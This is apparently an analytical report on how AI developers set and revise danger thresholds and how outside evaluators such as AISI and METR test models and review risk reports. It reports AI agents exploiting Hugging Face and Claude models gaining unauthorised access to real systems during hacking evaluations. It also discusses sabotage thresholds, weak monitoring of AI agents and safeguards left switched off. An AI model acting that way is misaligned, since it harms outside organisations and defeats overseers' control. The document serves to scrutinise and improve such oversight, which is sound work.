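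The attacker in the covert trial's threat model is the company that runs the chatbot. A developer is unlikely to list itself as a threat, and if it did, its own evaluators would be badly placed to test for this. Outsiders could do some of the testing, because covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest giving chatbots the same prompts repeatedly and checking whether the answers become more political.

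## How danger thresholds were set and changed

Even the best trial only measures an effect, such as how many more novices grew cells or how far opinion moved, and someone must still decide how large an effect is dangerous. Developers have several ways to turn a safety framework's wording into a threshold they can compare with a model's results.

### Ways to set a threshold

A developer can set a threshold by comparing the model with human experts. Virologists average 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, so a developer could treat any model that scores higher as dangerous. Outsiders can easily check such a rule. But Ho and Berg think a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of the real task, whereas a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk. By mid-2025 models had clearly outscored experts on most public biology benchmarks, so developers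 could no longer use those tests to show that a new model added little risk.

Another method is to set the threshold at a multiple of what people achieve without the model. This is closer to what a developer wants to know about misuse, but the same multiple means different things at different baselines. A fivefold increase takes a success rate from 2% to 10%, or from 15% to 75%, and is impossible from any baseline above 20%. Multiplying the odds instead avoids this problem. A baseline of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and five times those odds is 5 to 3, or 62.5%.

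A developer can also set a threshold by working backwards from the harm it is willing to risk. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* (Duvenaud, 2024) describes how a team at Anthropic tried this for sabotage by a model. The team measured how often a model succeeded in single interactions, simulated the hundreds of thousands of interactions in a year of use, and derived thresholds from the results.

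Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a model has 200,000 interactions a year and one in 10,000 gives it a chance to do serious damage, which makes 20 chances. If the developer will accept a 1% risk of at least one success, the model's success rate per chance must be no higher than

1 − 0.99^(1/20) ≈ 0.0005,

or about 1 in 2,000. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 6,000 trials without a single success to show this with 95% confidence. And if one interaction in 1,000 offered a chance, the threshold would have to be ten times stricter. The method makes the assumptions visible, but the answer is only as good as the guess about how often a chance arises.

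Finally, staff can look at all the evidence and make a judgement. Duvenaud's team first tried to combine thresholds for separate skills, such as hacking, planning and social engineering, but couldn't defend the combinations. Judgement can also take account of evidence that nobody planned for. But outsiders can't tell in advance what would change the verdict, and may not be able to tell afterwards. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on an Anthropic system card, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic's close calls are ultimately "a function of vibes", but that most of the resulting decisions are good.

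Whether a model crosses a danger threshold can depend on how the threshold is defined. If experts score 40% on a task, unaided novices 25%, and novices using the model 60%, the model crosses a threshold set at the experts' score. It falls far short of a threshold set at five times the unaided novices' score, and just short of one set at five times their odds of success.

All but one of the cases below involve Anthropic, partly because it publishes its policy changes with dates and reasons. Critics also write more about odd decisions than routine ones. The cases therefore can't show how typical they are, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

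### Claude Opus 4 and the fivefold threshold

Anthropic's policy in May 2025 paired each capability threshold with safeguards that the company had to adopt once a model reached it. A model reached the biology threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. The matching safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers) and tighter security. The policy also required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the threshold.

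For its trial on acquiring a biological weapon, Anthropic had also set a numerical threshold of five times the unaided group's score. That group scored 25%, so if scores were capped at 100%, the highest possible multiple was four and no model could have crossed the threshold. AI Lab Watch calls this threshold "absurd", along with the one for a set of questions on bioweapons. Anthropic may have chosen the multiple before it knew the unaided group's score, which would have been good practice even though the resulting threshold was useless.

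Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said Opus 4 had done better than earlier models at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the biology threshold, but it hadn't concluded that the model had done so. It adopted ASL-3 for the model as a "precautionary and provisional" step.

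So the burden of proof, rather than the fivefold threshold, decided whether Opus 4 needed stronger protections. If the policy had required evidence of danger before any upgrade, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its ordinary protections on the same results.

Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time without ASL-3 safeguards. It said the model remained below the thresholds of concern and repeatedly noted that it was less capable than Opus 4. As AI Lab Watch objects, a model can be less capable than a possibly dangerous one and still be unsafe.

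Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, about a week before the release, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Its argument about the novice threat was reasonable, but the timing deserves an auditor's attention. A developer can make crossing a threshold less burdensome by relaxing the safeguards it triggers, without changing the threshold.

### A retired test that came back

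When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it rejected its version of the LAB-Bench biology benchmark as saturated, but it later reported that the Claude 4 models were below its threshold on the test. These statements are hard to reconcile, because models already score about as high as they are going to on a saturated test, so a stronger model should reach any threshold at or below that level. The threshold may have been higher than any model was likely to score, or Anthropic may have changed the questions, the scoring or the threshold between the two releases.

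LAB-Bench was never a strong test of danger. Ho and Berg point out that its designers wanted to measure usefulness in ordinary biology research. In one part, the model has to find errors that the designers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The result can't have mattered much for Opus 4, which got the stronger safeguards despite scoring below the threshold. It might have mattered for Sonnet 4, but Anthropic mostly didn't say which tests its conclusion about that model depended on.

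### OpenAI's precautionary "High"

In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats but below its "High" threshold. OpenAI had defined that threshold in words and had not published a score that would meet it.

Three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as High in biology. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision a precaution.

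The definition of High hadn't changed in those three months, but OpenAI's treatment of uncertainty had. In April, OpenAI treated a model as not yet High when the evidence was doubtful, but in July it applied the stronger safeguards on doubtful evidence. One explanation is that the agent was more capable and the evidence more worrying, in which case the threshold was working as intended. Another is that OpenAI had finished building the safeguards, so applying the High label was much less of a burden. Dated internal records could show which explanation is closer to the truth.

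OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" turned out to be a useful warning. It showed readers which way the evidence was heading, which reporting only a pass would have hidden.

### From missing capabilities to working safeguards

By the end of that summer, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might help extremists make biological weapons. They could no longer argue that the models were safe because they lacked this ability, so they argued that filters would block dangerous answers and that security measures would stop criminals from stealing the weights.

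Anthropic took this further in June 2026 by releasing one model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of approved organisations. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain sensitive topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

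With this arrangement, the settings of the safeguards largely determine what the public can get from the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that two months after the launch, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they had caught too many harmless questions. It kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and other work that could be used for both good and harm. No capability evaluation could have detected this change, since the model's abilities were the same. But someone still had to weigh the inconvenience to biologists against the risk of helping an attacker, which is similar to the judgment needed to set a danger threshold.

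Safeguards can also be missing where a developer thinks they are working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic first deployed models with the ASL-3 classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Many of the vendors that hired these contractors couldn't have screened out even the kind of attacker described in Anthropic's lower biology threshold.

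Anthropic later had a Claude model search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but says it makes other undiscovered gaps more likely. It also raised its February estimate of chemical and biological risk from "very low" to "low".

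One advantage of the argument from safeguards is that testers can attack the safeguards directly to see whether they hold. But the safeguards have to hold on every route to the model, including routes the developer has forgotten, whereas a forgotten route does no harm when the model really lacks the dangerous capability.

### Automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to apply than its biology thresholds because it partly concerns the speed of progress across the company. In the July 8, 2026 version, Anthropic says a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also meets it if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate, automation plausibly accounts for much of the change, and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

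"Double the rate" is a demanding standard because progress compounds. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The baseline also has to be the higher of two rates, the one Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without such help.

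Anthropic had struggled with this threshold for months. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold's earlier version, but admitted that confidently ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's sabotage risks, which was close to what its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. This was a sensible way to handle an unclear result, since the extra work didn't depend on the verdict.

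The company rewrote the threshold in February and revised it twice more. In April it specified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, after readers noted that the February text could also mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. In July it decided not to count a speed-up from AI if other factors cancelled it out. That version took effect on July 8, a week before the end of the period covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

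By then the company's clearest tests had saturated. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that the risk rating stayed at "low" but with noticeably less conviction. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It also tested how well its models could substitute for its researchers. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Since the newer Mythos model scored lower, small differences on this test probably don't mean much.

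METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on evidence that Anthropic largely redacted. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said METR found that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, that its uncertainty interval was about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and that METR thought AI probably accounted for most of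 the acceleration.

A threshold of two lies well inside that interval, so the evidence is too imprecise to establish whether Anthropic had crossed it. The answer could also depend on the choice of baseline. If the true figure is 1.9, but AI had already made progress 10% faster during the comparison period, the figure would be about 2.1 compared with progress without AI. METR's estimate is also for October, while Anthropic's verdict was about July.

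METR's two conclusions are compatible, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk is high. But crossing the threshold still matters, because Anthropic's policy then counts the model as "highly capable". If Anthropic had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would have to delay development as needed until it could strongly argue that it had contained the catastrophic risk. The policy suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds, with lighter requirements, might be sensible. An earlier one would have made this disagreement less important.

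### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic calls its lower biology threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. CB-2 concerns new chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. It originally covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. On May 26, 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such a weapons project needs.

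Two weeks later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5. In the system card, it judged that the model didn't cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which sounds very much like the old threshold. The August Risk Report also said that Anthropic's models might give relevant attackers significant uplift but didn't meet the new wording. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 also put that model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

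Mythos 5.2 followed in November. To test it, Anthropic gave people demanding technical projects, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the bacteriophage task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At eight hours a day, 15 working days is about seven and a half times as long as the participants had.

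The quality of the work was less impressive, and no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. As before, it put strong biology safeguards on the public version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

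The May rewording could reverse the verdict this exercise supports. Saving an expert team nearly three weeks is significant help by most definitions, but replacing a world-leading specialist requires good judgement, and the model did badly on that.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably didn't cross the threshold, but wants to know what higher number would have counted as crossing it. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Gradual improvement is a problem too, since each model may look only modestly better than the one before. The policy partly guards against this by comparing a team using the new model with one that has only the best AI of 2023. This works only if staff keep comparing against 2023, even when the previous model is a more convenient baseline.

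### The charge of moving thresholds

All three of these rewordings in 2026, two for AI research and one for novel weapons, made a threshold harder to cross. If Anthropic were only correcting its wording as it learned more, some of the changes would probably have made a threshold easier to cross. The May change is the most troubling because it came two weeks before the launch of a model that seemed to fit the old description.

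Still, three changes are few, and if the direction of each were random, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Anthropic's revisions in 2024 and 2025 also added thresholds for AI research and state weapons programmes, so the longer history is more mixed.

The main reply to the charge is that fixed thresholds go out of date. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several breaches. It finished one set of evaluations three days late because staff were improving the elicitation. It replaced placeholder tests of autonomy with better ones, although the policy arguably required an amendment first. In one domain it didn't design its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety buffer, because nobody knew how to measure one with confidence. In the first two cases, following the policy exactly would probably have made the evaluations worse.

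Fixed thresholds can also make a developer less cautious. If Anthropic had followed only the fivefold rule, it might never have given Opus 4 stronger safeguards. A company that kept using saturated AI research tests would learn little about how fast its models were improving. In both cases, judgement led to more caution than the original test would have.

Mowshowitz still takes the thresholds seriously but no longer expects companies to apply them literally. Mowshowitz expects a company to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act as though the model had crossed it if the model technically stays below but seems dangerous. So far this has led to what look like good decisions at both Anthropic and OpenAI. But safety frameworks began as commitments to take specific actions if specific results occurred, and such a commitment means little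 if the company can revise it when the result arrives. Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never adopt strict ones, but wants a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is pending.

That seems right, and the May change shows why this matters. Anthropic's own plan for a model beyond CB-2 is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It arguably did this for the public by blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Its recommendations for the industry go further and call for security that could stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the weights, which filters on a public product don't provide. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations on its own, but a verdict that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have made any shortfall much more obvious.

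Anthropic deserves credit for describing both updated thresholds near the start of its August report. It also published a Claude model's review of the report's misalignment section. The model had access to internal messages, and its review revealed that the decision to raise the misalignment risk rating was "genuinely contested inside the company". Developers rarely disclose such disagreement, and this disclosure did not help attackers. Anthropic could do the same for its thresholds by saying who objected to a change and reporting the next model's results under both the old and new wording.

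## What outside and government evaluators found

Evaluators other than the developer usually make only some of the four design choices. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, built the network that OpenAI's newest models attacked in its latest hacking test, but compared the results with a danger threshold that OpenAI had written. METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports started from analysis that Anthropic had already done. Developers also decide how much outside evaluators can see and, often, how much they can publish.

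### A network with no planted way in

AISI tests models' hacking on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In its earlier ranges, the designers left a weak path for the model to find. One of these was The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model that completes such a range has followed a path the designers knew was there, but a real attacker can't be sure that a network has one.

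AISI did not plant a route into its new range, Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way into a company network that specialists had tried to make secure. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

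| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

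The formula for a run of failures also works for a run of successes. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%. This bound applies only to Zero Energy, since twelve attacks on one network are weak evidence about how many others the model could beat. The result for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that didn't finish, which would matter if the model was struggling in them.

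AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. This makes sense for measuring capability, but it means the results don't show what an ordinary user could do with the public version. No security team was watching the network, either. A real defender might have noticed the intrusion and cut the model off, and the median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have left plenty of time to do so. Finally, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start.

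This error could exaggerate a model's abilities, whereas most of the design flaws in earlier sections could hide them. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so if it had the same head start, the extra access alone wasn't enough to beat the network. The access could still have shortened the Astra models' runs or turned some failures into successes. Rerunning the test without the error would show how much difference it made.

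AISI has no commercial reason to want a low score because it doesn't sell models. It may gain some attention from an alarming score, though, so its evaluation design also needs careful review. In this case AISI disclosed all three conditions, so readers can make allowances for them.

Zero Energy also saturated the first time AISI used it. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models, but time and cost still do, since GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time. AISI will probably need a harder network or active defenders to measure how much better the next model is.

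### Whether the result meets OpenAI's threshold

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cyber capability when it launched the model, about two weeks before AISI published its results. AISI had tested a pre-release version from November 10 to 13. It said the results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

A model meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

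Zero Energy is mainly a test of the second. OpenAI could have disputed the result on the grounds that an undefended network may not count as hardened and that the definition refers to "targets" in the plural. But OpenAI had already accepted the rating, so the case can't show what would happen if a government evaluator thought a model was Critical and the developer disagreed.

The private evaluator Irregular got a more mixed result for GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes results from FrontierCyber, a set of challenges in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. These challenges are closer to the first part of OpenAI's definition.

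| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The Elite and AISI results are consistent because the two evaluators tested different abilities, and OpenAI's definition of Critical requires only one of them. The Elite results alone might suggest that GPT-6 Astra was well short of Critical, while AISI's would probably suggest that it had crossed the threshold. If OpenAI had written "and" instead of "or" in the definition, the Elite results would have been a strong argument against the rating.

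Irregular's difficulty levels may not match what models find difficult. GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard, though chance may explain some of this. A model's failure on every Elite challenge is therefore less reassuring than the "Elite" label implies.

### Testing models without permission

AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation because only OpenAI could supply an unreleased model with its safeguards off. Nobody needs permission to test a model whose weights are public. METR lists 15 evaluation reports it published between March 2023 and September 2026. It worked with the developer on 12 and produced the other three, which covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, without any company involvement.

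In those three cases METR could choose the tasks, the effort and the wording of its conclusions, and the developers could not veto or redact anything. But METR saw only the finished models. An outsider with only that access can design a good test of its own, but can't find out how the developer designed its tests or what the results were.

Governments often want to know how far these models are behind the leading American ones, and the answer depends heavily on which models the evaluator compares and when. In hacking tests, AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier than in 2025, when they were 6 to 10 months behind in its internal evaluations. The comparison covers frontier progress only up to February 2026, so it leaves out the more recent jumps from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its finding doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps.

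Suppose open-weight models are five months behind when a leading developer releases a much stronger model. An evaluator who ends the comparison the day before the release will report a small gap, while one who ends it the day after may report a much larger one. Either choice could be reasonable, but a government may want to make its own country's companies look strong or draw attention to a foreign threat. Readers should therefore know who chose the models and the cut-off date, and whether they chose them before seeing the scores.

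### What METR could see and publish

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026, with different amounts of access.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Evidence from after the model's release changed its view, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

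Many of METR's objections concerned how Anthropic had designed its evidence. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its threat model left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

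METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Publishing both was useful because readers could see which problems an outsider had to point out.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was relatively lightweight by the reviewers' own description. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

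METR had much more information for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the arrangements.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal Risk Report | Private Risk Report, about 15 staff interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use |
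| Staff | Three named authors | The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic held a veto in October and redacted nothing, while in November it gave METR far more evidence and then withheld most of the best evidence from the public. Jurkovic and colleagues had seen only one report, so Anthropic had much less to protect. A lack of redactions therefore doesn't prove that a process was open, since the evaluator may not have seen anything sensitive.

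A developer's power to veto publication affects what readers can conclude from published reviews, even when the developer doesn't use it on those reviews. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, five favourable and five critical, and the developer blocks three of the critical ones. Readers see seven reviews, five of them favourable, and have no way of knowing about the other three. Jurkovic and colleagues at least disclosed the veto. They also said that Anthropic's feedback had led only to minor changes and had not altered their conclusions.

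For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could freely state its main conclusions about risk, including that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The main limitation was that readers lacked the means to check those conclusions.

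Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to withhold information such as estimates of algorithmic progress. But Anthropic alone decided what to withhold, so it could also use redactions to avoid embarrassment. Someone trusted by both sides, such as a government institute, could read the unredacted version and check that each redaction matched the stated reason.

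Anthropic also kept some control over the questions. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers know this only because METR disclosed it.

### A figure just below two

Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR also had access to the private report, which contained details that readers of the public version could not have known. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private report put Anthropic's central estimate just below double. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true overall speed-up was more than double.

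METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". That wording was accurate, but it would have been equally accurate for a figure of 1.2. Because the danger threshold is two, outsiders most need to be able to distinguish 1.2 from 1.97.

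METR's own design choices affected its answer a good deal. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this index, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

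METR reported this range openly, and its overall judgement also drew on the interviews and internal data. Still, the assessment shows that using an outside evaluator doesn't remove the problem of choosing a measure. METR used the developer's own index, and it noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

### Paying for outside evaluation

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that a six-person METR team has employee-like access to Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. When it announced the arrangement in October 2026, Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions.

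In the same announcement, Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture seems to conflict with this. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture will test models and safeguards from inside the company, and each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay Accenture despite saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

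Before 2008, credit rating agencies had a similar arrangement with the banks that paid them. Accenture has many other clients, which should make it less dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator would be. But the team may still depend on the contract, and a consultancy may hope to sell the same client other services.

Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which creates a second potential conflict. Faculty helped Anthropic write computational biology tasks for the 2025 evaluation of Claude Opus 4. If the new team reviews those tasks or later versions of them, it will be judging its own firm's work. Anthropic could avoid this by giving that part of the review to someone else.

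Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. OpenAI, which announced its embedded assessors in November, also agreed terms with each of them individually. The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside evaluators can find problems even during a short period inside a company. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent three weeks examining the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. Unless evaluators also get access later, the public has to take the company's word that it fixed the flaws they found.

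### The dispute over METR's independence

METR does more of this work than most organisations, so its independence matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with a flat no. The essay responds to a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, that companies embed evaluators such as METR, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks.

Gyges starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to step aside. In November METR also disclosed that one member of its assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The review was a sensible precaution, but the job offer shows how easily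 people can move between evaluators and the companies they evaluate.

Staffing is another problem. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment took about half a person-year of work, which was enough to investigate one question in some depth but not to supervise a whole company.

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges argues that these are worth millions of dollars and so compromise METR's independence much as cash would. This seems too strong for tokens that METR uses to test the donor's own models, because the developer would have to provide those to any evaluator. The criticism is fairer for tokens that METR would otherwise have to buy for its other research.

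The argument about METR's other funding is weaker. Gyges traces $10 million from a RAND programme back to Coefficient Giving, a large funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. But Gyges admits having no proof that anyone who gave the money to RAND intended it for METR.

The most serious objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, because they work for the government. METR has noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and that risk could make even an honest evaluator cautious.

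METR's supporters have some good replies. METR has said that it doesn't claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight, so some of this criticism applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more general answer, though it isn't aimed at Gyges. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims because most of them are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra thinks outside investigators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can.

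If evaluators publish their evidence, their independence matters less. Other scientists can judge whether the evaluator's conclusion is sensible, and a company will find it harder to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Readers still have to trust that the evaluator isn't lying, but not that it made every difficult judgement correctly.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. Cotra had accepted that some redactions would be necessary, but these removed much of what would have let outsiders evaluate METR. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

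METR's record is also evidence, but it is ambiguous. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's survey, its misalignment evidence and the wording of its estimates, which a captive evaluator would be unlikely to do. But in all three reviews it agreed with the headline conclusion that the risk was low or very low. A sceptic might say that this is exactly how a friendly evaluator would behave, though an honest one would do the same if the risk really was low. Telling these explanations apart would take a case in which METR rejected a company's main conclusion and the company let it say so.

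### Incidents during development and testing

By early August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI had exploited Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. METR investigated, and its president later testified to a US Senate subcommittee (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). OpenAI said Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

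Apollo Research argues that final-stage testing could not have caught this incident. By then, agents may already have done damage during development or internal use. Better tasks or a stricter threshold wouldn't solve that problem. Someone has to examine models' behavior before they are finished, which is one of the main arguments for putting evaluators inside companies.

Some dangerous capability evaluations at Anthropic themselves caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models were running without cyber safeguards,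 as is usual in such tests.

Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on July 30. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts from hacking evaluations in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic used an AI agent for the search because there were too many transcripts for people to read quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs in which Claude also turned out to have had internet access.

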